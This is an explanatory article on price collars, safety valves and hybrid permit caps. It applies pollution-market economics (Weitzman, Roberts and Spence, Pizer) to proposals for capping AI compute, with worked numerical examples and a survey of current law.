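# Price collars, safety valves and hybrid caps for AI compute

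## Caps, charges and the regulation of AI compute

A hybrid cap is a permit system for a harmful activity in which the total amount allowed changes with the permit price, under rules the regulator sets in advance. In an ordinary permit system, often called cap-and-trade, a government decides how much of the activity to allow in a year, issues permits for that amount and lets firms trade them. A hybrid cap starts the same way, but because the government may have misjudged the cost, it releases more permits if they become very expensive and withdraws some if they become very cheap. The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence set out such a system in 1976, and carbon markets have since used versions of it.

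A safety valve is any rule, set in advance, that releases permits beyond the cap. Under a price ceiling, the regulator sells as many extra permits as buyers want at a preset price, called the escape price. A reserve also releases permits at an escape price, but only a fixed number, and once those are sold the limit is firm again. A price floor is a minimum permit price, which the regulator maintains by withholding or buying back permits. A price collar combines a price ceiling and a price floor.

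Economists developed these devices to regulate pollution. More recently, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed several limits on compute, the computing work that companies use to develop or run AI systems. Whether such a limit should have a safety valve is still disputed.

### How a permit market sets a price

Suppose a government caps an activity at 100 units a year and the firms in the industry would otherwise use 150. The firms must give up 50 units between them, and trading in permits determines which firms do. A firm that would lose $5 million by giving up one more unit will pay $3 million for a permit, and a firm that would lose only $1 million will sell at that price. Trades continue until no such pair of firms is left. At that point the last unit is worth the permit price to every firm, because a firm that valued another unit more highly would still be buying.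 Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* traces the idea to the economist John Dales, who saw that permits would flow to the firms for which cutting back costs most, so that the industry as a whole meets the cap at the lowest cost.

The regulator can therefore learn from the price what one more unit of the activity is worth to the firms that want it, which is also the cost of tightening the cap by one unit. A hybrid cap uses this information, which the regulator did not have when it set the cap.

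A tax reaches the same result by setting the price instead of the quantity. The regulator sets a price per unit, and firms cut back until their last unit is worth just that price. The quantity can then vary, whereas under a cap the permit price can vary widely. Hsu reports that the auction price in the carbon market of the north-eastern United States fell 30 per cent between June and September of 2009, a recession year.

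A price ceiling combines a cap with a charge. In *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, Jacoby and Ellerman (2002) point out that how it works depends on the price the regulator sets for exceeding the cap. If that price is far above the expected cost of compliance, it is a penalty that firms will hardly ever pay, and the cap holds, but if it is far below, it is effectively a tax. Denmark once capped the carbon emissions of its power sector about 30 per cent below their recent level and charged roughly $5 a ton for emissions over the cap. Power companies could be expected to pay the charge often, and Jacoby and Ellerman classed the scheme as a tax with tradable exemptions.

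### Weitzman's rule

A regulator with perfect knowledge could get the same result with a tax or a cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for a regulator that must commit before it knows what compliance will cost. The better choice depends on the slopes of the marginal damage and marginal cost curves. Marginal damage is the extra expected harm from one more unit of the activity, and marginal cost is what firms lose by giving up one more unit. A fixed price does better if the marginal damage curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a fixed quantity does better if it is steeper.

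As a formula:

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Δ (delta) is the expected advantage, in money, of a fixed price over a fixed quantity, so a positive Δ favours the price. Weitzman wrote the formula for a good that the regulator wants supplied, such as clean air. Here that good is compute that companies forgo. B is the benefit of forgoing it (the harm avoided) and C is the cost. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve. It is negative because each further unit forgone averts less harm than the one before, and its size is the steepness of marginal damage. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive. σ² is the variance of marginal cost around the regulator's estimate, which measures how wrong that estimate is likely to be.

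The first term is a loss and the second is a gain. The gain comes from flexibility. Under a fixed price, firms cut back less when doing so proves expensive and more when it proves cheap, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. The loss arises because the quantity varies, with variance σ²/C″², and where marginal damage is rising, an overshoot does more harm than an equal undershoot prevents. In an invented example, the regulator's typical error is $4 million a unit and marginal cost rises by $2 million with each unit. The quantity then typically misses its target by two units, and flexibility saves $4 million on average. If marginal damage rises by $1 million a unit, the variation does $2 million of extra harm, and the fixed price is better by $2 million. If it rises by $6 million a unit, the extra harm is $12 million, and the fixed quantity is better by $8 million.

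For carbon dioxide, the rule points towards a price. One year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so, as Jacoby and Ellerman argue, the damage from another ton hardly depends on how many tons were emitted that year. They make an exception for a threshold, a level beyond which harm jumps, such as the point at which an ice sheet begins to break up. Near a threshold, controlling the quantity matters most. Weitzman's own example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would be efficient in the economist's sense, but it could end in disaster if too few aircraft came.

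Weitzman also noticed that the formula is lopsided. Δ falls without limit as marginal damage gets steeper or marginal cost gets flatter, but it becomes very large and positive only if both curves are nearly flat and damage is the flatter of the two. A planner who is unsure of the slopes therefore has some reason to prefer quantities, to avoid very bad mistakes.

Uncertainty about the harm affects the formula only if it is linked to uncertainty about the cost. If compute is most valuable to companies when it is also most dangerous, the case for a fixed quantity is stronger, because under a fixed price companies would use more compute at the worst time. That link is quite plausible for AI, where the same discovery can make a system more profitable and more hazardous. The formula is also an approximation that assumes modest errors and straight-line curves, so it does not fit a sudden jump in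 harm. It still indicates the direction, but it can't be expected to give a value of Δ for a catastrophe.

In Weitzman's analysis, the regulator sets each producer's quantity and producers cannot trade. Tradable permits remove one drawback of this approach, because the firms that can cut back most cheaply do more of the cutting. Weitzman also considered only a single price or a single quantity, because these are simple to communicate, and he granted that something like a two-tiered price might do better. Roberts and Spence took up that possibility two years later.

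### Why compute

"Compute" means both the hardware and the work it does. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares a count of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. Companies use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the model to answer users. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP and estimated that OpenAI used about the same amount each year to answer its users.

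A regulator can count compute, unlike capability or risk. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and others can verify the figure afterwards. Companies that rent out computing power can help, since they can measure use without seeing how a customer's model works, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

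*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts American control of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, and a handful of companies train the leading models. This concentration makes a limit easier to police, but it also means a permit market would have only a few large buyers. One of them could hoard permits to deny them to a rival, and the price would then reflect more than the value of using compute.

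Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months, so a fixed limit in FLOP permits more capable systems every year. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Many estimates include only the final training run, while the European Union's AI Act adds the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and, when a small model is trained on a large model's output, adds the compute used to train the large model to the small model's count.

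### Three kinds of compute cap

A compute cap can limit one training run, one company's research or the industry's total compute, and only a cap on the industry's total can support a permit market.

Most published proposals limit the compute used in a single training run. The best known is a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Its main provision, called a global compute cap, bans any AI system whose development takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of what Bornstein and Bedi report for the largest recent runs. Despite its name, it does not limit the world's total compute. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are and rehearse stopping a run that was about to exceed the limit. A yearly conference would review the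 limit, and a new international agency could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. A state that found the ban too costly could not pay to exceed it, but it could leave the treaty on six months' notice.

Later proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and finds that four of them specify a compute limit. The strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread that reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Aguirre and a later plan by Miotti both set the limit at the top of that range.

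A per-run cap gives developers nothing to trade. Each developer may do as many runs below the cap as it can afford, and if one uses less compute, the limit on the others doesn't change.

A company-level cap limits how much compute a developer spends on research in a given period, however it divides that compute into runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would log every job in GPU-hours (one specialised AI chip working for one hour), adjust for chip quality, sort the jobs by purpose and publish totals checked by an independent auditor. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 per cent of its compute to 19 per cent and moves most of the difference to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay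 by a year the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes minimums of 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for openly published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including capabilities research. Both proposals limit shares, so a company that doubles its stock of chips may double the compute it spends on research. A fixed yearly allotment of GPU-hours would prevent this.

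Neither a per-run cap nor a company-level cap produces a permit price if companies cannot trade their allotments. The regulator can still charge for excess use under either cap, for example with a fee for each FLOP above a run's limit or each GPU-hour above a company's allotment. The fee works as an escape price for the company that pays it, but the regulator has to set it without a market price for the extra compute.

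A tradable cap limits developers' combined total and lets trading determine each one's share. The clearest example is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Governments there cap the production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and let the holders trade them. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, production may grow fourfold a year, the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion chips of the H100 class (a leading AI chip of 2023), and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The reviewer expected a higher price given the scenario's assumptions. The compute permits cover building chips, not the FLOP that companies later run on them, so the cap restrains research only indirectly. *Redistributive Policies for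 the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the system as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots whose proceeds go to the public, and adds that selling permits before anyone builds makes the tax harder to evade.

Bornstein and Bedi offer the most detailed permit scheme for AI, though their purpose is different: they want to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers only inference, because they think a cap on development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Each year, every large company would receive free allowances of electrical power, equal to its FLOP count times a benchmark for power per FLOP times an adjustment factor. Efficient companies could sell or save their leftover allowances, and companies that exceeded their allowances would face a harsh penalty, though Bornstein and Bedi don't specify its size.

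In the model, a company pays a running cost *a* and a permit price *b* per FLOP, and adds computing until the last FLOP is worth *a* + *b*. Without permits it would continue until the last FLOP was worth only *a*, so the scheme reduces its computing whenever *b* is above zero. But the model takes *b* as given, and the allocation rule may not keep it above zero. Allowances grow with a company's own FLOP count, so a company that exactly meets the benchmark, with an adjustment factor of one, receives enough to cover all its current computing. The scheme therefore rewards efficiency without limiting total computing to a set amount, and it has no price ceiling or floor.

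### What the law does now

No law appears to cap compute in any of these three ways. The rules that mention FLOP use a threshold to trigger duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, as under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, a developer that crosses the threshold has to report, test or monitor its model, and may then continue. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most powerful models centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). American export controls have kept advanced chips from Chinese developers by restricting who may buy them, but they do not cap the total.

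Bills in Washington could go further without capping compute. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Another draft, circulated in October, would class any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

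Nobody seems to have published a full design for a compute price collar, with a cap, an escape price, a floor and rules for moving between them. Arguments for and against one have to rely on the economics of pollution and on what people believe about the dangers of AI.

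## How Roberts and Spence combine permits with a penalty and a subsidy

The economics of the price collar begins with a pollution scheme in Roberts and Spence (1976), *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. Like Weitzman, but independently of him, Roberts and Spence studied how to regulate when the regulator is uncertain about costs. They proposed combining permits with charges so that each makes up for a weakness of the other. Permits keep total pollution from running very high. A payment for unused permits encourages firms to cut pollution further than the cap requires if that proves cheap, and a fixed penalty lets them exceed the cap if meeting it proves very expensive.

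Applied to compute, the simplest version works as follows. The regulator issues L permits, each good for one unit of compute in a year, and companies trade them. At the end of the year it compares what each company used with the permits it holds. A company that used more than its holding pays a penalty p for each unit of the excess, and a company that used less receives a subsidy s for each unused permit. The regulator announces L, p and s in advance. For a company that used e units and holds l permits:

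payment to the regulator = p(e − l), if e is greater than l

payment from the regulator = s(l − e), if e is less than l

The subsidy s must not exceed the penalty p. If it did, one company could hand a permit to another and pay p for the resulting excess, while the other collected s for leaving the permit unused. They could then share the profit of s − p without changing their compute.

A company that pays the penalty p has complied with the rules. Stranlund (2009) points out in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* that charging for each excess unit is equivalent to selling unlimited extra permits at the same price. So the penalty p is a price ceiling, the subsidy s is a price floor, and together they form a price collar. A company that neither held enough permits nor paid the penalty would be breaking the law, and deterring that takes a separate and much harsher sanction.

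### Why the permit price stays between s and p

Suppose the subsidy is $40 million for each unused permit and the penalty is $60 million for each unit above a company's permit holding. No company will pay $65 million for a permit when it can pay the $60 million penalty instead. A company also won't sell a permit for $35 million, because the regulator will pay it $40 million to leave the permit unused. The market price must therefore be between $40 million and $60 million.

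Where it lies depends on what compute turns out to be worth. Imagine an ordinary cap of L permits with no penalty or subsidy, and call the price in that market q. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, distinguish three outcomes:

- If q is between s and p, the permit price is q and companies use exactly L units. Nobody pays the penalty or collects the subsidy.
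- If q is above p, the permit price is p. Companies exceed the cap until one more unit is worth only p to them.
- If q is below s, the permit price is s. Companies leave permits unused until the last unit they still use is worth s.

In each case all companies face the same price, as they do under an ordinary cap. The penalty also limits hoarding. A company that bought up permits to keep them from a rival could raise the rival's cost no higher than p, since the rival can always pay the regulator the penalty instead.

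### Why the best hybrid cannot do worse than a tax or a cap

A tax and an ordinary cap are both special cases of the scheme. The regulator gets a tax by setting the subsidy and the penalty at the same level, t. A company's bill is then t(e − l) = te − tl, whether it is over or under its permit holding. The tl term is fixed once the company has its permits, so the company behaves as if it paid a tax of t on every unit, and the number of permits affects only who pays whom. The regulator gets an ordinary cap by setting the subsidy at zero and the penalty so high that no company would choose to pay it.

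A regulator can always choose L, s and p to reproduce the best tax or the best cap, so the best hybrid does at least as well as either. Stranlund credits Roberts and Spence with showing that in most cases it does better. The exception is constant marginal damage, where every unit does the same harm. A tax equal to that harm then gives the right quantity whatever compute is worth, and Burtraw, Holt and colleagues note in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (2022) that a mixed system adds nothing in this case.

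The guarantee holds only when the hybrid's settings are optimal. A hybrid with a badly chosen escape price can do far worse than a sensible tax, as the numbers below show.

### A worked example

Let E be the industry's total compute in a year, in some convenient unit. Values and harms are in millions of dollars. One more unit is worth X − E to the companies and does expected harm of E, so each unit is worth less and is expected to do more harm than the one before. X is 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability, and the regulator has to set its policy before it knows which.

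At the best quantity, the value of the last unit equals the harm it does. Setting X − E equal to E gives E = X/2, which is 40, 50 or 60.

When the quantity is *d* units away from the best one, the value and harm of one more unit differ by 2*d*. The total loss is the area of a triangle with base *d* and height 2*d*, which is *d*². Missing by 10 units in either direction therefore causes a loss of 100.

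Under a tax of 50, companies use compute until X − E = 50, which gives 30, 50 or 70 units when X is 80, 100 or 120. The tax misses the best amount by 10 units in the low and high cases and by nothing in the middle case. The average loss is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.7. A cap of 50 also misses by 10 in the low and high cases, but in the opposite directions, allowing too much compute when it is worth little and too little when it is worth a lot. Its average loss is also 66.7. Weitzman's 1974 rule predicts this tie when the two curves are equally steep.

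The cap of 50 units now has a price floor of 40 and a price ceiling of 60. When X is 80, the fiftieth unit is worth only 30, so companies would rather take 40 for an unused permit. They cut back until the last unit is worth 40, which happens at 40 units. When X is 100, the fiftieth unit is worth 50, and the cap holds. When X is 120, the fiftieth unit is worth 70, so companies pay 60 a unit to go over the cap and stop at 60 units. The quantity is right in all three cases, so the loss is zero.

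| Policy | Use if X = 80 | Use if X = 100 | Use if X = 120 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quantity | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Tax of 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 66.7 |
| Cap of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, ceiling of 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Cap of 50, ceiling of 60, no floor | 50 | 50 | 60 | 33.3 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, no ceiling | 40 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Cap of 45, ceiling of 60, no floor | 45 | 45 | 60 | 16.7 |
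| Cap of 50, ceiling of 30, no floor | 50 | 70 | 90 | 466.7 |

Without the floor, in one case out of three companies use 50 units when they should use 40. The loss is 100 in that case, or 33.3 on average. Without the ceiling, the same loss occurs when X is 120. A ceiling of 30, well below the harm from the extra units, is seven times worse than the plain tax.

With a ceiling alone, the loss is 33.3 if the regulator leaves the cap at 50, but tightening the cap to 45 halves the loss to 16.7. Stranlund proves more generally, for straight-line curves, that a regulator that adds a ceiling without a floor should issue fewer permits than under a plain cap and, where marginal damage is rising, should set the ceiling above the best tax. If high and low costs are equally likely, total use will then be lower than under the plain cap more than half the time, as it is here in two cases out of three. A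 safety valve therefore need not make a policy looser overall, provided the regulator chooses the cap and the valve together. In Stranlund's model, steeper marginal damage calls for a higher ceiling and somewhat more permits, and companies then use the ceiling less often.

Regulators have tended to worry about the price ceiling and neglect the floor, although Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn (2010) argue in *A Symmetric Safety Valve* that the most important price swings in permit markets had been collapses. They estimated that a floor in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits would have been worth between $1.5 billion and $8.25 billion a year from 1995. In their simulation of the electricity industry, a ceiling without a floor led investors to expect lower permit prices and put less money into cleaner technology, which raised emissions in the long run.

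The collar loses nothing here only because X has three possible values, and the floor, cap and ceiling each handle one of them. If X could also be 90 or 110, with all five values equally likely, the same collar would lose 10 on average. Moving the floor to 42.5 and the ceiling to 57.5 would reduce the average loss to 5, the lowest any collar can achieve. The collar would still do much better than the best tax or the best cap, each of which would lose 50 on average.

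### Many permit types

The remaining loss arises because the price companies face jumps at the cap, while the harm from each additional unit rises gradually. With one type of permit, companies save s by giving up a unit when total use is below the cap and pay p to add one when it is above. In an appendix, Roberts and Spence made the price rise in more steps by issuing several types of permit at different prices.

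Two types of permit are enough to produce the best quantity in every case of the five-value example. Suppose the regulator issues 45 permits that earn 40 each if unused and 10 permits that earn 50 each if unused, and charges 60 for each unit beyond the 55. Companies leave the 50-earning permits unused first, so the industry faces a price of 40 for use below 45 units, 50 for use between 45 and 55, and 60 above that. When X is 90, the forty-fifth unit is worth 45 to companies. They would earn only 40 by giving it up, and they would lose 50 by using another unit, which is worth less than that to them. They therefore stop at 45, which is the best quantity. In the other four cases they also use the best quantity, which is 40, 50, 55 and 60 respectively.

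With more types of permit, the steps become smaller, until the staircase almost matches the marginal damage curve. Companies then pay a price for their last unit equal to the damage that unit does to everyone else, so they choose the right quantity whatever X turns out to be. Roberts and Spence showed that the method can approximate any damage curve as closely as the regulator likes, as long as marginal damage never falls as use rises. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues add that it can handle a suspected tipping point, because the price rises steeply where marginal damage does. The regulator has to know roughly where the tipping point is.

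Roberts and Spence noted that each type of permit needs its own market with enough traders to be competitive, and that dividing the permits into more types leaves fewer traders in each market. A few companies would buy most of the permits for compute, so even two types might be too many.

### Minimum auction prices in place of the subsidy

Auctions solve the problem of thin markets by keeping a single type of permit. Burtraw and colleagues propose that the regulator publish a schedule of how many permits it will sell at each price and let the bids determine both the price and the number sold. Each step in the schedule is a block of permits with its own minimum price. The carbon market of the north-eastern United States already has one such step above its price floor.

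Burtraw and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Virginia, where groups of 12 people bid for permits over 30 rounds with real money at stake. Compared with a fixed supply, a supply that shrank as prices fell raised permit prices early on, kept them higher and made them less variable. The experiment covered only steps just below the expected price, so its results apply to the lower half of a collar, not to an escape price. The proposal also relies on buyers bidding roughly what permits are worth to them, which is reasonable in a competitive auction but less so if three or four companies buy nearly all the permits.

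Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn point out that auctioning permits with a minimum price also removes the need for a subsidy. If a government gives permits away, it can maintain a price floor only by paying companies for the ones they don't use. In the worked example, when X is 80, it would pay 40 each for ten unused permits, or $400 million. In an auction, it would offer 50 permits at no less than 40 each, sell 40 of them for $1.6 billion and keep the other ten. Companies would use the same amount of compute and face the same marginal price, but they would pay the government instead of being paid by it.

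California and Québec run their joint carbon auctions this way. The California Air Resources Board (2026) offered about 49 million permits in August 2026, subject to minimum prices that the two governments set each year. In February the auction price was $27.94, exactly the minimum, according to E&E News' *Dismal California carbon auction sparks call for higher permit prices*. In May it was $28.81, 87 cents above the minimum, according to *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote* (von Kaenel, 2026). The February and May auctions therefore produced two of Roberts and Spence's three outcomes.

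However, a minimum auction price is weaker than a subsidy. The subsidy is available for every unused permit, so nobody sells a permit for less than the subsidy. An auction minimum applies only to the permits the government is auctioning. If companies already hold plenty of permits, they can trade them below the minimum instead of buying at the auction.

Auctions have a similar difficulty with ceilings. Hasegawa and Salant (2012), in *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Continual Compliance*, model a market in which firms can save permits and must surrender them as they pollute. Firms hold permits only if the price rises as fast as the interest rate, so the price climbs at that rate between auctions. Even if an auction brings the price down to the ceiling, the price soon rises above it. The government can keep the price within the limits by standing ready to buy at the floor and sell at the ceiling,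 as long as it has enough permits to sell. But Hasegawa and Salant found in a companion paper that this also fails when firms surrender permits only after a delay. Roberts and Spence's penalty doesn't depend on a stock of permits, because a company can always pay it when it settles its account. A designer who wants a dependable price ceiling for compute permits would do well to keep the penalty, even if an auction replaces the subsidy.

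### Weitzman's version without trading

Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, reached a different hybrid in 1978. He gave each firm its own target and combined a price with a fine that grows with the square of the distance from the target. For a company that uses e units of compute and has a target of g, the charge would be:

charge = te + (k/2)(e − g)²

Here t is a price per unit and k is the weight on the target. The price of one more unit is t + k(e − g), so it rises steadily as the company uses more. The scheme is a plain tax if k is zero and effectively a fixed quota if k is very large. Weitzman showed that the best value of k is usually in between. When firms' costs vary independently, k should equal the slope of marginal damage. It should be higher when costs move together, because then all the firms overshoot or undershoot at once. AI companies' costs probably do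 move together, since the companies use the same chips and learn from the same discoveries.

If the industry in the worked example were a single company, with t at 50, a target of 50 and k at 1, the price of one more unit would be 50 + (E − 50), which equals E. This price matches the marginal damage curve, so the loss would be zero for every value of X.

The lack of trading matters when there are several companies. Suppose two companies have targets of 25 each, and one uses 30 units while the other uses 20. The total is still 50, so one more unit from either company does 50 of harm. But the larger user pays 55 for its last unit and the smaller user pays 45. Moving one unit from the smaller user to the larger would gain about 10 without any extra harm, but Weitzman's scheme doesn't allow it. He accepted this because he thought a regulator could not fairly make a firm's payment depend on what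 other firms do.

Weitzman also assumed that the regulator could not set a tax, watch the result and adjust. Firms that expect the rules to change soon will not take them seriously, and many of their investments are hard to reverse. Roberts and Spence's scheme suits the same conditions because the permit price can move while the rules stay fixed. For compute, Weitzman's version would fit a company-level cap with non-tradable allotments, where the regulator has no market price to guide it.

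### What the regulator must know

To choose L, s and p well, the regulator has to know how likely each of the three price outcomes is and what firms' costs would be in each. Kennedy and colleagues find that this generally means knowing the distribution of costs among the actual firms in the market, which is more than a regulator can expect to know. They could solve the problem exactly only for two firms, each with a cost equally likely to fall anywhere within a known range. In that solution, the cap equals the use the regulator would expect under the best tax, and the floor and ceiling are equally far below and above that tax, as in the worked example, where the floor is 40, the tax is 50 and the ceiling is 60.

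Kennedy and colleagues then simulated 30,000 draws of the two firms' costs and compared each policy with the choice of a regulator with perfect information. The total cost to society, counting both harm and compliance, was on average 0.71 per cent higher than under that regulator with a tax, 0.30 per cent higher with Weitzman's scheme and 0.21 per cent higher with Roberts and Spence's. In the worst draw, the excess was 12.2 per cent with the tax, 5.0 per cent with Roberts and Spence's scheme and 2.7 per cent with Weitzman's.

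On average, the choice of scheme seems to make little difference, but in the worst draws compliance cost almost four times the ideal amount under the tax and about 2.7 times under Roberts and Spence's scheme. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a regulator might reasonably give up trading and use a simpler rising price. However, their simulation left out shocks that hit all firms together, such as a breakthrough that made compute more valuable to every company. Such a shock would probably widen the gap between a tax and either hybrid.

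In the version with many steps, the regulator needs much less information about costs. If the steps trace the whole marginal damage curve, it doesn't have to estimate what compute is worth to anyone, because companies reveal that by how far up the curve they buy. But it has to know the curve, or at least its expected shape. Nobody has estimated this curve for compute, and much of the disagreement over safety valves is about its shape.

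## The case for a compute cap with an open price ceiling

An open price ceiling lets companies exceed the cap by any amount if they pay the ceiling price. Economists who wanted this for carbon accepted the extra emissions because they thought a badly chosen cap could cost far more than those emissions would. Much of their reasoning applies to compute too, but it depends on how harm grows with use, which may differ greatly between compute and carbon.

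### Why economists wanted a ceiling for carbon

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. As Jacoby and Ellerman recall, many Americans thought their country's limit was far too strict. Economists estimated that meeting the Kyoto limits would require a carbon price of $50 to more than $200 a ton. Studies of the reductions' benefits, or of the cheapest way to stabilize greenhouse gas levels, supported a near-term price of only $5 to $14. Advocates of a safety valve proposed selling unlimited permits at about $25, and hoped that a known maximum price would make the treaty easier to ratify.

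The proposal loosened the target and replaced the quantity limit with a price whenever the target proved expensive. Jacoby and Ellerman thought a price was the right instrument for carbon anyway. If politicians insisted on a cap, an escape price close to the harm from another ton of emissions would keep the cap's cost from rising far above its benefit.

*Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (Pizer, 2002) estimated the value of such a ceiling. The working paper behind it, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997), gives the details. In Pizer's model of the world economy, output produces emissions, which build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature. Warming reduces output, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the temperature rise. Pizer drew thousands of possible futures with different growth rates, costs of cutting emissions and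 damage from warming. He then searched for the tax and the cap that would do best on average if governments had to choose before knowing which future they were in.

The best tax started at about $7 a ton of carbon in 2010 and was worth $337 billion more than doing nothing, while the best cap was worth $69 billion, about a fifth as much. A cap becomes very costly in futures where the economy grows fast, because emissions would otherwise be high and each further cut costs more than the last. To avoid those losses, the best cap had to be so loose that it had no effect in more than three-quarters of the futures.

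Pizer also tested a much stricter cap, which would hold emissions at their 1990 level, with different escape prices:

| Escape price per ton of carbon | Expected gain or loss, in billions of 1989 dollars |
|---|---|
| $20 | +272 |
| $50 | +146 |
| $100 | −287 |
| $150 | −739 |
| No ceiling | −3,359 |

A $50 ceiling turned an expected loss of more than $3 trillion into a gain. Even a $100 ceiling removed over 90 per cent of the loss, although the chance that anyone would buy extra permits at that price in 2010 was only about one in four. Most of the expected loss came from a few very expensive scenarios, and the ceiling limited costs in those scenarios.

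By contrast, the best possible hybrid beat the best tax by only about $2 billion. The ceiling was valuable in Pizer's model mainly because it limited the cost of a cap that was too strict. This matters for compute because a government might choose a cap in a hurry and in fear, with little idea of what it would cost.

### What a ceiling would do for a compute cap

The cost of a compute cap would be hard to observe even afterwards, because much of it would consist of discoveries, such as medical treatments, that came late or were never made. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled one part of the cost, which is what customers lose when an AI company diverts compute to safety research to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit. In the model, a policy designed to work even if safety research proved rather unproductive cost customers 13 per cent of the value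 of five years' service. The cheapest policy of the same type cost 4.1 per cent if the regulator could count on safety research being as productive as Gan's baseline assumed. Both figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

An escape price limits the cost of each unit of compute above the cap, but the total cost still depends on demand. At an escape price of $60 million, no company has to give up a unit worth $100 million to it. Suppose the cap is 100 units and companies would otherwise use 150. Beyond what they paid for the first 100 permits, they can lose at most 50 times $60 million, or $3 billion. If they would otherwise use 300 units, they can lose up to $12 billion.

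A price ceiling may help a cap become law. Morgenstern (2004), in *Climate Policy Instruments*, points to a Senate bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman that would have capped most American carbon emissions at their 2000 level. Its sponsors considered a safety valve but left it out. The Senate defeated the bill by 55 votes to 43 in October 2003, with opponents stressing its potential cost. Models' estimates of the cost of Kyoto had differed almost tenfold, and opponents of fixed limits routinely used this spread to argue against them. Morgenstern argues that if the realistic alternative is no cap at all, a cap with a ceiling is the stricter policy. He adds that environmentalists who expect cuts to be cheap have little to fear from a ceiling, because if they are right, the price would never reach it.

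One defeated bill is weak evidence, because opponents also objected to the United States acting alone, and nobody knows whether a ceiling would have won over the seven senators the bill needed. Morgenstern also reports a worry that a safety valve would look too much like a tax. For AI, that resemblance might help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The charge for extra permits might qualify, but it is less clear that the cap would.

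Pizer argues that a ceiling could also help a cap survive once it is law. If costs become extreme, governments will probably relax a fixed cap, and companies that expect this have a reason to make costs look high. In the carbon case, they might postpone research or keep inefficient plants running. An AI company could cancel a popular medical project and blame the cap. With a ceiling, a company gains nothing under the existing rules by exaggerating its costs, because it can already buy unlimited permits at the ceiling price. It could still lobby for a lower ceiling.

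Trading moves permits to the companies that value them most, but it can't create more of them. If companies want 110 units that are each worth over $60 million to them and the cap is 100, they have to go without ten of them. A ceiling at $60 million lets them buy all 110. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero (2026) counts this as an advantage of taxes over caps, but adds that the highest bidders may also be the most dangerous. For example, a company that expects to use AI to speed up its own AI research might outbid hospitals.

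Calero also worries that a fixed cap creates what AI researchers call an overhang, a gap between what companies are doing and what they could do. The gap widens as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve while the cap holds. A larger overhang makes breaking the rules more tempting, puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers and leads to a bigger jump if the cap ever ends. Under a tax, companies buy more compute as it becomes more valuable, so less of an overhang builds up. An open ceiling works the same way once the permit price has reached it.

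Calero acknowledges that the brake weakens as AI improves. Climate proposals dealt with a similar problem by raising the escape price, typically by 3 to 7 per cent a year above inflation, according to Morgenstern. That would probably be much too slow for compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a unit of compute does about two and a half times as much after a year.

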